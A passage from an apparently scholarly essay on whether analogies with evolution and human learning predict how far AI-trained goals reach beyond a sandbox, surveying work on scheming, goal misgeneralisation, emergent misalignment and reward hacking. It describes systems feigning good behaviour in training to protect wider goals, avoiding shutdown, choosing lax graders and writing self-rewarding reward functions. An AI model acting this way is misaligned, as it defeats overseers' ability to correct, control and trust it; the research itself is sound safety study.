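Another commenter thought this exaggerated the number of likely outcomes. Many different networks could pass a given test, but there is evidence that training tends to find simple ones, so most of the strange ones may hardly matter. Developers can also specify billions of examples of what they want, which is why language models speak English and dogs don't. The staff member agreed that simplicity matters but didn't think it solved the problem. The commenter wasn't claiming that AI is safe, and agreed that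 developers might choose the wrong data.

A preference for simple goals is less helpful for keeping goals local. Ngo and colleagues argued that a goal without a time limit is simpler than the same goal with one. Training that favors simple goals might therefore avoid bizarre goals but produce ones that reach further than developers wanted.

Developers could test whether a system's goals extend beyond the current episode by offering it a small advantage in a later episode for giving up some reward in this one. A system that accepted would get less reward, so training would discourage it from accepting again. But it might learn only to refuse offers of that kind, or offers that looked like tests, while its goals still extended to later episodes.

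Dogs are weak evidence about how far AI goals will reach. A dog is mostly attached to people it knows, which could be because of how people bred it or because it has no concept of a stranger in another country. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* describes a hypothetical dog with superhuman intelligence, which might replace its human owners with more loving ones and fill the world with happy dogs. In this scenario, breeding has succeeded in making dogs love their owners, and the goal becomes dangerous only when the dog can understand and change the whole world.

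By choosing the reward, developers could also remove one possible cause of worldwide ambition. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, suggests that evolved aliens might share the human hunger for power because natural selection is so competitive. It reports that optimists see AI as different in this respect. Developers don't have to reward a system for dominating others, though they could still accidentally reward it for gathering resources, as Ngo and colleagues suggested.

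### A person's lifetime as a comparison

Pope prefers to compare AI training with learning during a person's life, which leaves natural selection out almost entirely. In this comparison, the brain's inborn reward circuits, which respond to things like sugar, pain and affection, correspond to the reward that developers define, and the adult's values correspond to the goals of the trained system.

Pope gives several reasons for this choice. Brains and neural networks both have an enormous number of connections, which learning changes directly. Human evolution happened only once, but there are billions of people with different brains and upbringings. Researchers can also watch people learn and run experiments on them, whereas they have to guess at much of what happened in the ancestral environment. He roughly estimated that 60% of our evidence on how training shapes goals should come from human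 learning, 4% from evolution and 36% from other sources, including experiments on AI. He later said he had moved a lot of weight to the AI experiments.

Pope concludes, fairly optimistically, that what people value has a lot in common with what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and he doubts that becoming vastly more powerful would lead this person to get rid of them. He accepts that people don't try to maximise the activity of their reward circuits. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them intense pleasure but killed a member of their family. So a person's values differ from the reward that shaped them, but they are related to it in an understandable way.

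The dog lover example is reassuring about whether training will produce alien goals, but worrying about how far trained goals will reach. The rewards came from particular dogs that were close enough to stroke, yet the resulting wish is about dogs this person will never meet, including some born after the person's death. If AI systems learn as people do, a system could receive all its rewards inside a sandbox and still come to care about what happens outside it.

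The button example also supports this, because a person who refuses to press it chooses a relative's life over the signal in their own brain. But not every human value extends so far. Someone can love chocolate all their life without coming to care whether other people have any. The dog lover had also learned from a world in which people talk about distant animals and the future, so experience with one dog might not have been enough.

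Barnett and colleagues also prefer the comparison with human learning. They argue that someone who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will reliably come to think so too, and they take this as a case of getting what you train for. But in their example the surrounding culture does the training, while in Pope's comparison the inborn reward circuits do, and the two can conflict. Medieval Italian bankers grew up in a Church that condemned usury, and many of them earned interest anyway, sometimes by disguising it as profit from exchanging currencies. Some later gave money to the Church to atone, so they seem to have learned the moral rule without letting it control their business.

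A rule against lending at interest also applies beyond the setting in which people learn it. Children learn the rule from people around them, but it isn't about those people, so someone who sincerely accepts it will probably disapprove of a moneylender in a country they have never visited.

One weakness of the comparison with human learning is that nobody designed the human reward circuits to produce good people. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* notes that it can feel good to humiliate someone or get away with a lie. Parents have to work against these rewards, while AI developers can choose not to offer them. The essay therefore likens gradient-based training to human learning in how finely it changes the learner, and to breeding in that someone outside decides what to reward.

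### The designer who would be surprised

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, agrees with Pope that evolution isn't the closest comparison to AI training. In his version, the genome corresponds to the program that developers write to train a system, and learning during life corresponds to running that program. He argued in 2025 that this comparison should still worry us.

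Byrnes imagines a demigod called Ev who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted each of them to have high inclusive fitness. She gave them a powerful ability to learn and inborn drives, such as a liking for sugar and a dislike of injury. She tested them in Africa, adjusted the design until they behaved as she wanted, and left. In the story, human genes hardly change while she is away, so anything that surprises her in 2025 must come from what people have learned and built.

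Ev would find people eating ice cream and exploring imaginary worlds in video games without leaving the sofa. Some care intensely about their tattoos or about where Jupiter is in the sky, and others take drugs to change the appetite or attention span she gave them. All the old drives are still there, and Byrnes admits that Ev could have predicted some of this behaviour. But she probably didn't expect most of the details, and her humans are now much further from maximising their fitness than they were in her tests.

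Byrnes blames open-ended learning. People come up with ideas, keep the good ones and build on them. This changes the world they live in and gives them options that Ev never tested. In 2025, he thought that publicly available AI models couldn't yet do this on their own to any significant degree, so his argument is about systems that can. They might behave well in every situation their developers thought of, then discover possibilities the developers hadn't considered.

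One optimistic reply is that people can have preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do. For example, they can oppose creating a new plague without knowing how to make one. If a system has learned what people want, it might apply this to its own discoveries, and ask when it is unsure. A commenter added that developers give AI models a far more detailed description of good behaviour than Ev gave humans. Developers can also watch their systems, while Ev was away for 100,000 years. Byrnes agrees that supervision makes an important difference, but doubts that people could keep up with a system constantly developing new ideas.

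Most of Ev's surprises involve new triggers for old drives, or new ways of satisfying them. Ice cream is still something people want to eat. Even people interested in Jupiter usually care about what its position means for their own lives. Byrnes thinks that culture, given enough time and technology, often drifts towards things that stimulate our drives more directly, such as social media and virtual friends. If this were the only trend, many goals would become more local, because a convincing imitation nearby could replace the real thing.

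The same open-ended learning also gave people the idea of a long future that they might influence, and a goal about the next thousand years depends on that idea. So Byrnes's story is good evidence that a designer can fail to predict what a learner will do, but we can't use it to predict whether the learner's goals will widen or shrink. It does suggest that a short sandbox test could miss a change in either direction.

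### Whether the human example is evidence at all

Pope's 2023 essay was mainly about a "sharp left turn", Nate Soares's name for a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities after which its good behaviour no longer holds. Soares supported this prediction with human history, in which culture and technology advanced very quickly by evolutionary standards. Pope thinks this happened because culture let people pass on what they had learned, which had previously been lost at death. AI developers don't discard learning this way, so he concludes that human evolution gives no reason to expect a similar jump in AI.

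Pope compared evolution to a car company whose cars explode because the insane clowns who run it use landmines as hubcaps. He argued that other manufacturers have nothing to learn from this company, since they would never do the same. Mowshowitz replied that if such a company had dominated the market and built the best cars in the world, we would learn something about how far to trust other companies. He also objected that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, because the mechanism nearly always differs in some way.

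Pope answered in terms of probability. Let *H* be the hypothesis that some general feature of learning systems causes sharp left turns, and let *E* be the human take-off. Bayes' rule gives

odds of *H* after seeing *E* = odds before × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*).

Suppose *H* starts with a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If *E* has a 90% chance when *H* is true and a 10% chance when it is false, observing *E* raises the odds to 9 to 4, or about 69%. But if causes peculiar to human evolution would have made *E* just as likely even if *H* were false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of *H* stays at 20%. Pope thinks the human take-off is close to the second case.

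The calculation also applies to the reach of goals. *H* is now the hypothesis that capable learners generally widen their goals, and *E* is the fact that some people have worldwide aims. An inborn drive for power or a particular cultural history could have produced such people even if *H* were false. The human example is therefore weaker evidence for *H* than it first appears, but it would be worthless only if these other causes made *E* as likely when *H* is false as when *H* is true, which nobody has established.

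The researcher Jan Kulveit questioned whether Pope knows what caused the human take-off. Animals already had many ways to pass things on without genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams behind. About 10% of the neurons in two areas of a monkey's cortex respond both when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it sees another make the same movement, which could help it learn by copying. Kulveit finds it odd that no species had already started passing on more knowledge if doing so would have been such a huge advantage.

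Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of culture, when ideas began to spread and compete from brain to brain, and that this could have depended on stumbling upon some small but crucial innovation. A commenter objected that imitation conveys much less than speech, because it shows an animal how to do something but not why it works. This objection doesn't undermine Kulveit's main point that Pope's account is uncertain, which he can show without having found the true cause. He shares Pope's scepticism about drawing strong conclusions from human evolution.

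Kulveit also remarks that evolution kept the brains of other species mostly in line with fitness. If brains in general tended to diverge from fitness, we might expect to see more of this in other animals. The human exception fits the idea that culture is an important part of the cause, but it also fits the idea that a brain first needs a certain level of general intelligence. With only one such species, we can't easily separate the two explanations.

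### Experiments instead of analogies

Some critics now think the whole comparison is no longer useful. One likens it to estimating how many people will die in a particular war. An average of past wars is a reasonable start if you know nothing about this one, but it hardly matters once you know who is fighting and with what weapons. On this view, evolution may have been a sensible guide to AI in 2005, but researchers can now train systems by almost any method they like and see how they behave in new situations.

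Barnett made a different complaint in 2024, that people choose analogies to suit their conclusions. He quoted a comparison between raising an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which could tear your face off when it grows up, and asked why the comparison didn't use a golden retriever instead. A commenter replied that Barnett's own forecast, which extended current trends, also relied on a resemblance between existing AI systems and future ones.

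Experiments are the better guide to what a given method of training does. They can also test the reach of a system's goals directly, by giving it opportunities that its training never included. But if Byrnes is right that the largest surprises come after a long period of independent learning, an experiment that lasts a few days may not reveal them. Human history covers a long enough period, but it is a single, poorly recorded run. It can suggest what to look for, such as whether a system's goals change as it learns about the wider world.

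The differences have quite separate effects on the two questions:

| Difference from natural selection | Whether the goal is the intended one | How far the goal reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Selection edits genes that build a learner, while gradients edit the learner | Helps developers wherever an unintended goal lowers the score | Little direct effect, because neither process acts on desires that leave the score unchanged |
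| Modern people are new brains that learned in a new environment | Weakens the human example, though less for inborn drives such as taste | Large effect, because people formed their widest goals in surroundings that were already wide |
| Fitness gives sparse feedback, while training can give it often | Helps when developers can frequently score what they want | Makes nearby goals easier to learn but doesn't rule out distant ones |
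| Developers choose data and rewards, as breeders do | Helps with traits that developers think to test | Helps only if they test for reach, and a preference for simple goals may favour wide ones |
| A person's learning is a closer comparison than evolution | Suggests that values stay related to past rewards, though new options can bring surprises | Gives some support to wide goals, because people with nearby rewards can come to care about distant things |

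## Rewards confined to a sandbox

A forager who crossed the hills at the edge of the band's territory found fruit, game and other people, much as at home. A taste for ripe fruit and a wish to be well thought of were just as useful there. Events beyond the hills could also affect fitness. A drought in the next valley might bring hungry strangers, and relatives who had married into another band might share their food in a bad year. Selection could therefore favour some attention to distant things, and no boundary separated places where a drive affected fitness from those where it didn't.

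When a system repairs programs in a sandbox, a checker computes the reward from its tests, and nothing that happens outside the sandbox can change it. Concern for the outside world therefore never earns the system extra reward. Human drives spread from a small part of the world to a larger part of the same world, which contained the same kinds of things, so they never had to cross such a boundary.

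The contrast is weaker for the most distant places and times, because selection never rewarded concern for other continents or later centuries either. But people who care about them learned about them first, and a system in a sandbox may not have learned about anything comparable.

### What a system knows when it enters

The sandbox determines which events affect the reward, but not what the system has already learned when training there begins. Suppose developers start with random weights and train a theorem prover on nothing but formal mathematics, with a reward of 1 for each valid proof. The system has no concept of a computer, a company or next year, so it can't form goals about them. Its goal may well have no time limit, but without a concept of tomorrow it can't plan to prove more theorems then.

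By contrast, developers pretrain a language model before placing it in the sandbox, training it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. By the time it receives its first reward for repairing a program, it can already describe data centres, bank accounts and elections. Ngo and colleagues expect broadly-scoped goals to arise mostly when systems generalise beyond the data used in fine-tuning, the later stage that includes training on rewards, though these situations may still fall within the pretraining data. Such a model has been trained on many descriptions of the outside world but has not yet acted in it.

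Pretraining also gives a model information about itself. Ngo and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, questions on topics such as its own architecture and training, and it answered 85% of them correctly. They use the term "situational awareness" for the ability to apply such knowledge when choosing actions. A goal about what happens after the episode can affect a system's behaviour only if the system has enough situational awareness to know that something follows the episode.

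The goals might come from pretraining too. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) considers what Agent-3, an imagined future system, would want. One of his hypotheses is that pretraining teaches a model to play many characters and later training locks one of them in. The system's goals might then come partly from science fiction about powerful AI. He leaves open whether reinforcement learning would remove this effect. The forum post *Non-myopia stories* describes a similar possibility, in which a model trained on short tasks lapses into simulating a person with long-term plans.

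If that happened, the goal would reach outside the sandbox without having spread from anything inside it. The closest human parallel is the British petitioners, who learned to care about slavery from what other people wrote and said, rather than through a drive that expanded by itself.

Kokotajlo also gives an example of a goal that does come from the training environment. Agent-3 plays thousands of computer games during training and develops a desire to make score counters go up. If someone later adds a shiny counter to the messaging program it uses at work, the counter distracts it. The desire carries over from the games to the job only because the new counter triggers it, and it still concerns only a number on the screen in front of the system.

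### Goals that training can't tell apart

Two goals can lead to the same behaviour throughout training and still differ in how much of the world they cover. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) formally defines the goals that training leaves open. It represents a goal as a list of numbers θ, which assigns a reward to every possible state of the world. *S*<sub>train</sub> is the set of states the agent visits in training, and *S*<sub>ood</sub> is the set of all other states. In each state *s* in *S*<sub>train</sub>, the trained agent takes an action *a*.

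The training-compatible goal set, *G*<sub>T</sub>, contains every θ for which *a* has the highest expected reward in *s*, for all these pairs of *s* and *a*.

Suppose a game level contains ten coins, and an agent has learned to collect all ten. One candidate goal is "coins in this level", which gives 1 for each of these coins and nothing for anything else. Another is "coins anywhere, ever". If nothing the agent can do in the level affects coins elsewhere, those coins add the same amount to the value of every action under the wider goal. Both goals then rank the actions identically, so both are in *G*<sub>T</sub>, and more episodes of the same kind wouldn't remove either.

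Suppose the level also has a lever that takes as long to pull as collecting two coins and puts 50 extra coins in a later level. An agent whose goal is to collect coins only in this level ignores the lever and gets ten, while an agent whose goal is to collect coins anywhere and at any time pulls it, because 8 + 50 is more than 10. Training that counts only the coins in the present level teaches the agent to leave the lever alone, which removes "coins anywhere, ever" from the set of candidate goals.

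Krakovna and Kramar use the set to ask whether a trained agent would let someone shut it down in a new situation. They take any compatible goal that makes the agent choose shutdown, and swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for another state that the agent could keep returning to. Neither state occurred in training, so the altered goal is still compatible, but the agent now prefers to keep running. If *n* states are suitable for the swap, each goal that leads to shutdown has *n* counterparts that lead the agent to avoid it. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals therefore result in the agent avoiding shutdown, which is 90% when *n* is 9.

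The result requires that the agent value later rewards almost as much as immediate ones, that no reward be negative, and that the agent be unable to return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. It also requires that training be equally likely to produce any goal in the set, the assumption that matters most for the question of reach. A goal confined to the level assigns zero reward to every state outside it, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid or seek shutdown there. If training picked the rewards for outside states at random, they would almost never all be zero, so the assumption nearly rules out confined goals in advance. Krakovna and Kramar list this assumption among the simplifications they would like later work to examine.

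### An illustration with odds

Training probably does prefer some compatible goals to others. To see how such a preference could combine with evidence from training, suppose the wide goal starts out favoured by 4 to 1 because it is simpler to state. Suppose also that a system with the wide goal would behave in the rewarded way only half as often as a system with the confined goal, whenever an episode makes concern for the outside costly. Each such episode then halves the odds, so after *k* of them

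odds of the wide goal = 4 × (1/2)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With these invented numbers, two costly episodes bring the odds to even, and five bring them to 1 to 8, a probability of about 11%. If there are no costly episodes, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%, however many other episodes the system goes through.

Gradient-based training isn't literally Bayesian, because it changes a single network in small steps, whose order may affect the outcome, rather than adjusting the odds of two goals kept side by side. Some evidence still suggests a resemblance. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) estimated how often stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient-based training, finds each function that fits the data. These frequencies correlated closely with the probabilities from a Bayesian calculation, which strongly favoured simple functions. Smaller differences remained and depended on the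 training settings.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also models training as an update from a starting preference for simple predictors. Its model corrects for the fact that a network learns less from each example than an ideal Bayesian learner would. The five episodes that lowered the score in the illustration might therefore have to be fifty or five thousand in practice. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) notes that many learning systems begin with simple solutions that fit badly and move on to complicated ones that fit well. A network might similarly begin with an unrestricted goal and acquire a restriction once the restriction improved its score. None of this work was about agents' goals, so it supports the illustration only loosely.

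In a closer test, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*) trained simulated mice to find cheese in mazes. In most mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, so going to the corner worked as well as going to the cheese. In a small proportion, the cheese was somewhere else. With ordinary training, the mice learned the wrong goal unless the cheese was away from the corner in at least about 10% of mazes. The same happened in a task with keys and chests. In a third task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, moving it off the dish in 1% of mazes was enough for the mice to learn the right goal.

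A short calculation shows why rare exceptions may have no effect. If a fraction α of the mazes are exceptions and the score in each maze lies between 0 and 1, a mouse that fails only in the exceptions loses at most α on average. Training never reaches a perfect score. If it stops within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, the wrong goal can survive. The odds illustration is misleading here because it implies that five episodes in which the wrong goal lowers the score have the same effect in a run of ten as in a run of a million. In the experiments, their effect depended on their share of training.

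Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that look for mazes where the mouse does much worse than it could and train on those more often. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, all of them worked when only 1% of mazes distinguished the goals. The most advanced method worked in all three tasks even when the share was 1 in 100,000, although it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for every maze. When the training data contained no such mazes, a method succeeded only if it could edit ordinary mazes into ones that distinguished the goals.

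The two goals in these experiments differ in kind but not in scope, since neither concerns anything outside the maze. Testing scope would require choices like the one with the lever. A sandbox contains no such choices unless developers add them, which might require simulating an outside world. The illustration still supports one claim, that training puts no direct pressure on the wide goal if having that goal never lowers reward on the training tasks.

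### Pressures towards wide goals

The illustration assumed that simplicity favours the wide goal, as Ngo and colleagues suggested. *Non-myopia stories* gives the example of an AI rewarded each day according to how many stamps it collects that day. For this AI, "maximize stamps indefinitely" would be a simpler goal than "maximize stamps up until 11:59 pm today".

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith doubts that such savings amount to much. His argument is about goals that would lead a system to seek power, but it also applies to time limits. A capable model already has concepts of rewards, days and deadlines, so it only has to pick out which concept will guide it. If it had 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, about a thousand trillion, an efficient code could pick one out with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the simplest goal could save no more than about 50 parameters over an average one, in a model that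 might have a trillion.

Whether 50 is small depends on why training favours simplicity. The reason Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler goal frees parameters for other useful work, in which case 50 in a trillion is negligible. But if a goal's starting probability halves with every extra bit in its description, saving two bits is enough to produce the 4 to 1 odds in the illustration, and saving 50 would produce odds of about a thousand trillion to one. Nobody can work out the starting odds by comparing the lengths of two English sentences.

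A separate argument is that restricting a goal takes work. Carlsmith gives the example of a model given five minutes to solve a maths problem. It might learn to want the problem solved, and nothing in that goal makes it stop caring when the five minutes are up. He notes that people often discount the future because it is uncertain or beyond their influence, not because it doesn't matter to them.

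Carlsmith is more sceptical of comparing AIs with people who adopt very long-term goals after thinking hard about ethics. Some people have little interest in such reflection and do their jobs perfectly well without it. Others reflect and still choose to focus on the near future. He worries that AI safety researchers who care about the next trillion years too readily assume that any rational mind would do the same.

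Carlsmith thinks longer training episodes also make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely. Training on month-long episodes doesn't push a system to care about galaxies five trillion years from now any more than training on five-minute episodes does, but a system that has practised predicting consequences over a month has more of the habits that a still longer goal would need. He also suspects that a system trained to care about a year would more readily go on to care about the indefinite future, but says he can't justify this.

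Developers also have commercial reasons to want systems that pursue long-term results. Waiting a year to measure the profits from each attempt would be too slow, so they may reward short-term work according to somebody's estimate of its later effects, as the managers do in Carlsmith's company example. In an example from *Non-myopia stories*, an AI adds features to a program, and a programmer scores each feature by guessing how many users it will attract. The AI may learn to make the same forecast and use it to choose features.

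Under this arrangement, later events still can't affect the reward, but the programmer's expectations about them can, so the AI can get more reward by considering the outside world. Safety training can have a similar effect because, as Carlsmith points out, developers want a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years.

Long jobs don't always require an AI with long-term goals. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to earn a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year. They use an AI that cares only about their approval of the next step it proposes. If the person can recognise good steps, even if they couldn't invent them, the AI can guide them through the whole plan without caring how it turns out. This depends on the person judging well and on the AI being unable to seize control of its reward.

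A system's awareness that it is being trained could create another pressure toward wider goals. Suppose the stamp collector wants only blue stamps and passes up others, which lowers its reward. *Non-myopia stories* suggests that training might correct this by making the system care about getting blue stamps at any point in the future. It would then collect every colour for now, to keep training from changing its goal, and pursue blue stamps later. Its reward would rise, even though its goal would cover a longer period and be no closer to the intended one.

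Carlsmith questions whether gradient-based training could find this route, because it makes tiny changes that each improve the score, and a slightly longer time horizon might bring no benefit. He compares the system to a man who mostly wants to spend the evening with his family. No tiny change to the connections in the man's brain seems likely to make him devoted to the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule the route out, since people have also had strong but mistaken intuitions that eyes couldn't evolve in small steps.

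Some training methods select across episodes as well as within them. *Non-myopia stories* describes 100 stamp collectors. Gradients update them every ten days, and every 50 days a second process copies the 50 best over the 50 worst. A collector that gave up stamps today to get more next month could do well under the second process, even though the gradient updates select against it. Engineers who try several training methods and keep the best run a weak version of the same process. Carlsmith thinks such effects are generally too weak compared with gradients to matter much.

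### Pressures towards confined goals

Considering the world outside the sandbox can reduce a system's reward even if nobody designed a penalty for it. Carlsmith's maths system might spend its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within the next century. If the system wants the problem solved eventually, this could be a better use of the time than attempting it now. But the system would submit no solution, so training would make such letters less likely. Even a system that only briefly considered long-term consequences would have slightly less time for the task.

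Developers can add to this pressure by giving the system choices like the lever. This should work best before the system understands that it is in training. Once it understands this, a system that wants coins for all time might leave the lever alone because it expects that training would change its goal if it pulled the lever. Both goals would then lead to the same behaviour, so the episode would no longer halve the odds. Carlsmith therefore suggests training systems intensively in this way before they become situationally aware, and researching how to detect and control when that happens.

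That advice suits a system trained from scratch better than it suits a language model. If pretraining has already taught the model how developers train AI, it may be able to recognise the lever as a test immediately or soon after entering the sandbox. But a model can know about training in general without using that knowledge in the middle of a task, so the method may still work on models that know a good deal about themselves.

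A system that behaves well only to protect a wider goal also has to work out that good behaviour serves that goal, and keep checking whether it is time to stop. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra thinking outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, and that developers could increase the disadvantage by giving systems less time to think. A system that has a wide goal but never sees a chance to act on it probably needs the least extra thinking.

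Some tasks are also easier to solve without considering the outside world. Whether a proof is valid depends only on its steps, and whether a chess position is checkmate depends only on where the pieces are. A system can represent success at these tasks entirely in terms of symbols or pieces, and modeling the outside world would add work without helping. By contrast, people judge a cancer treatment by whether the patient is alive and well years later, and nobody knows how to define success adequately without including this. For tasks like that, a goal confined to the sandbox may be harder to learn than one that extends outside it.

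Training might also not produce a goal that could widen. A commenter on *Non-myopia stories* expected the stamp collector to repeat the sorts of behaviour that had led to stamps before, without working out which action would bring the most. Another replied that a system able to plan would do better, because it could adapt to a change before losing reward over it. The second commenter has a good point about varied tasks, where planning helps. In a narrow sandbox, though, fixed habits may be enough, and a system can have a habit of picking up stamps without caring about stamps outside the sandbox.

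### Which systems share the human cause

Premise 4 was that what made human goals reach so far is also present when an AI is trained on rewards inside a sandbox. In the best-supported account of the cause, general concepts make a wider goal possible, and teaching or an insatiable drive then leads someone to adopt it.

Premise 4 fails for a theorem prover or game player trained from scratch, even one whose goal has no explicit time limit, because it has neither the concepts nor the teaching. Developers could change this by connecting the system to the internet and continuing to train it, but it would then form its goals in wider surroundings, as modern people do.

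Premise 4 is much more plausible for a language model that enters a sandbox after pretraining, particularly if caring about the outside world never lowers its reward or if the tasks consistently reward gathering resources. Outside events can't affect the reward, but the model has already learned about the outside world. As Kokotajlo points out, reward doesn't constrain what a system does in situations unlike its training, and its behaviour in those situations depends on whatever preferences it has for other reasons. For a language model, many of those preferences could come from pretraining.

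The human comparison fits less well when a large share of the training tasks penalise attention to the world outside the sandbox. Our ancestors faced no particular penalty for caring about other continents, since they didn't know of any. Developers can add such a penalty, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues give some reason to think it would work if those tasks were common enough or the training method sought them out. However, their simulated mice had no knowledge of being in training, so the result may not carry over to an AI that does.

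Systems that developers train on long tasks with real consequences are in some ways the most like people, because distant events can affect their reward or somebody's estimate of it. But the argument from human evolution is hardly needed to explain how these systems' goals could extend to the wider world, because the reward itself favours attention to it.

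## Trained systems outside their training environments

Researchers can test how far a trained goal extends by moving a system into a setting unlike its training and watching what it pursues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this with simple video games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and described their results as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation.

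### A coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a character starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the episode ended when the character reached the coin. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

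"Get the coin" and "go right" were both goals consistent with the agent's training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often, and doing so in more levels helped further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later found that the share needed varies from task to task.

The CoinRun agent had two parts, which learned different wrong goals. One part chose the moves, and the other predicted how much reward was still to come. The predictions were highest near the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. To find out which goal controlled the agent's behaviour, the researchers let the character pass through the wall. If the agent's goal had been to be at the wall, it would have stayed there. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

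Training episodes always ended at the wall, so the agent never learned to stop there. The goal it learned had no built-in limit, much as Ngo and colleagues expect of goals without a time limit. When the researchers removed the wall as an obstacle, the agent pursued this goal into places that training had never included. But the goal still concerned only a character's position in one level of a game, and the agent had no concept of anything outside the game to care about.

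Two other experiments give clear examples of new triggers. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. In another maze, an agent got a reward for opening chests, which required keys, and during training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was carrying.

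To separate a wrong goal from simple incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two probabilities for the path τ that an agent takes in the new setting:

- *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ), the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over the possible goals.
- *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ), the probability of the path if the agent is following a fixed rule for what to do in each position, averaged over the possible rules.

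Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but a system's path τ is, on average, more probable for an agent pursuing a goal, *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ), than for a device responding to inputs without one, *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ). In a small grid, this calculation gave a probability of over 99.9% that a system was pursuing a goal if it walked to the place where its target used to be. The probability was about 7% for a system that had memorised a route and got lost when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger systems. It also can't measure a goal's reach, since a local goal and a nonlocal one may lead to the same path.

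Langosco and colleagues compare their agents with people, who also pursue proxies. The comparison is fair, but the goals in these experiments, like a taste for sugar, concern only what is close at hand.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Language models make a better test of reach, because they have learned about the outside world before the narrow training begins. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without disclosing them. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The fine-tuned model's answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and advice that could get the user killed.

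Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. In one of their control experiments, the user explained that the insecure code was for a class on computer security. The assistant's code was the same, but this training didn't make the model misbehave elsewhere.

The main change is in what triggers the bad behaviour. Training covered only requests for code, but afterwards a question about almost anything could trigger a malicious answer. It is much less clear whether the model also acquired a goal that concerns more of the world. Some of its answers were about ruling the world, but a model could write those by playing a villain for a paragraph, without having that goal. This fits Kokotajlo's hypothesis about the characters a model learns in pretraining. If that hypothesis is right, the worldwide ambitions came from human writing, and training on insecure code only made the model more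 likely to express them.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect, though not in every model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work that found it in several model families, even when training changed the weights in only a very restricted way. According to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open-source models, and reports that the effect was concentrated in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B has 70 billion, so size can't be the only factor. The training data probably matters too.

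Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure misalignment. They usually have another AI model grade the answers, and count those that score below some threshold. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes a study in which applying different judges or thresholds to the same answers substantially changed the measured rate. The usual measure also doesn't distinguish a model that has become malicious from one that has just become worse at answering questions.

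*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models mastered the narrow task first and became misaligned later, which suggests that the misbehaviour isn't simply part of learning the task. In most cases, stopping the training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow task, but found no strong run that behaved better in general while doing at least as well in training. So the last improvements on a task may sometimes bring the misbehaviour.

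Zhang and colleagues also examined the activity inside models before the narrow training, while the models read the questions later used to test them. This activity partly predicted how aligned their answers would be after training. The result supports the idea that what carries over from narrow training depends on what the model had already learned, although *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the cause of the broad generalisation as still contested.

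### Cheating with and without permission

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the task didn't intend. This is a milder kind of misbehaviour than writing insecure code, which can hurt the person who asked for it. Taylor and colleagues wrote about a thousand examples of an assistant reward hacking on small, harmless tasks, for instance by filling a poem with the words the grader was looking for, and trained several models to imitate them.

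The models went on to hack kinds of tasks they hadn't seen. Given a choice of graders, they preferred less knowledgeable ones, and when they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them high rewards. The situations and methods were new, but the goal may still have been no wider than a good score on the present task. One of the models, GPT-4.1, also fantasised about becoming a dictator, encouraged users to poison their husbands and, in imaginary scenarios, tried to avoid being shut down, none of which would have improved a score. But these models learned by copying written examples, not from rewards, so the study doesn't show what happens when a system discovers in training that cheating is rewarded.

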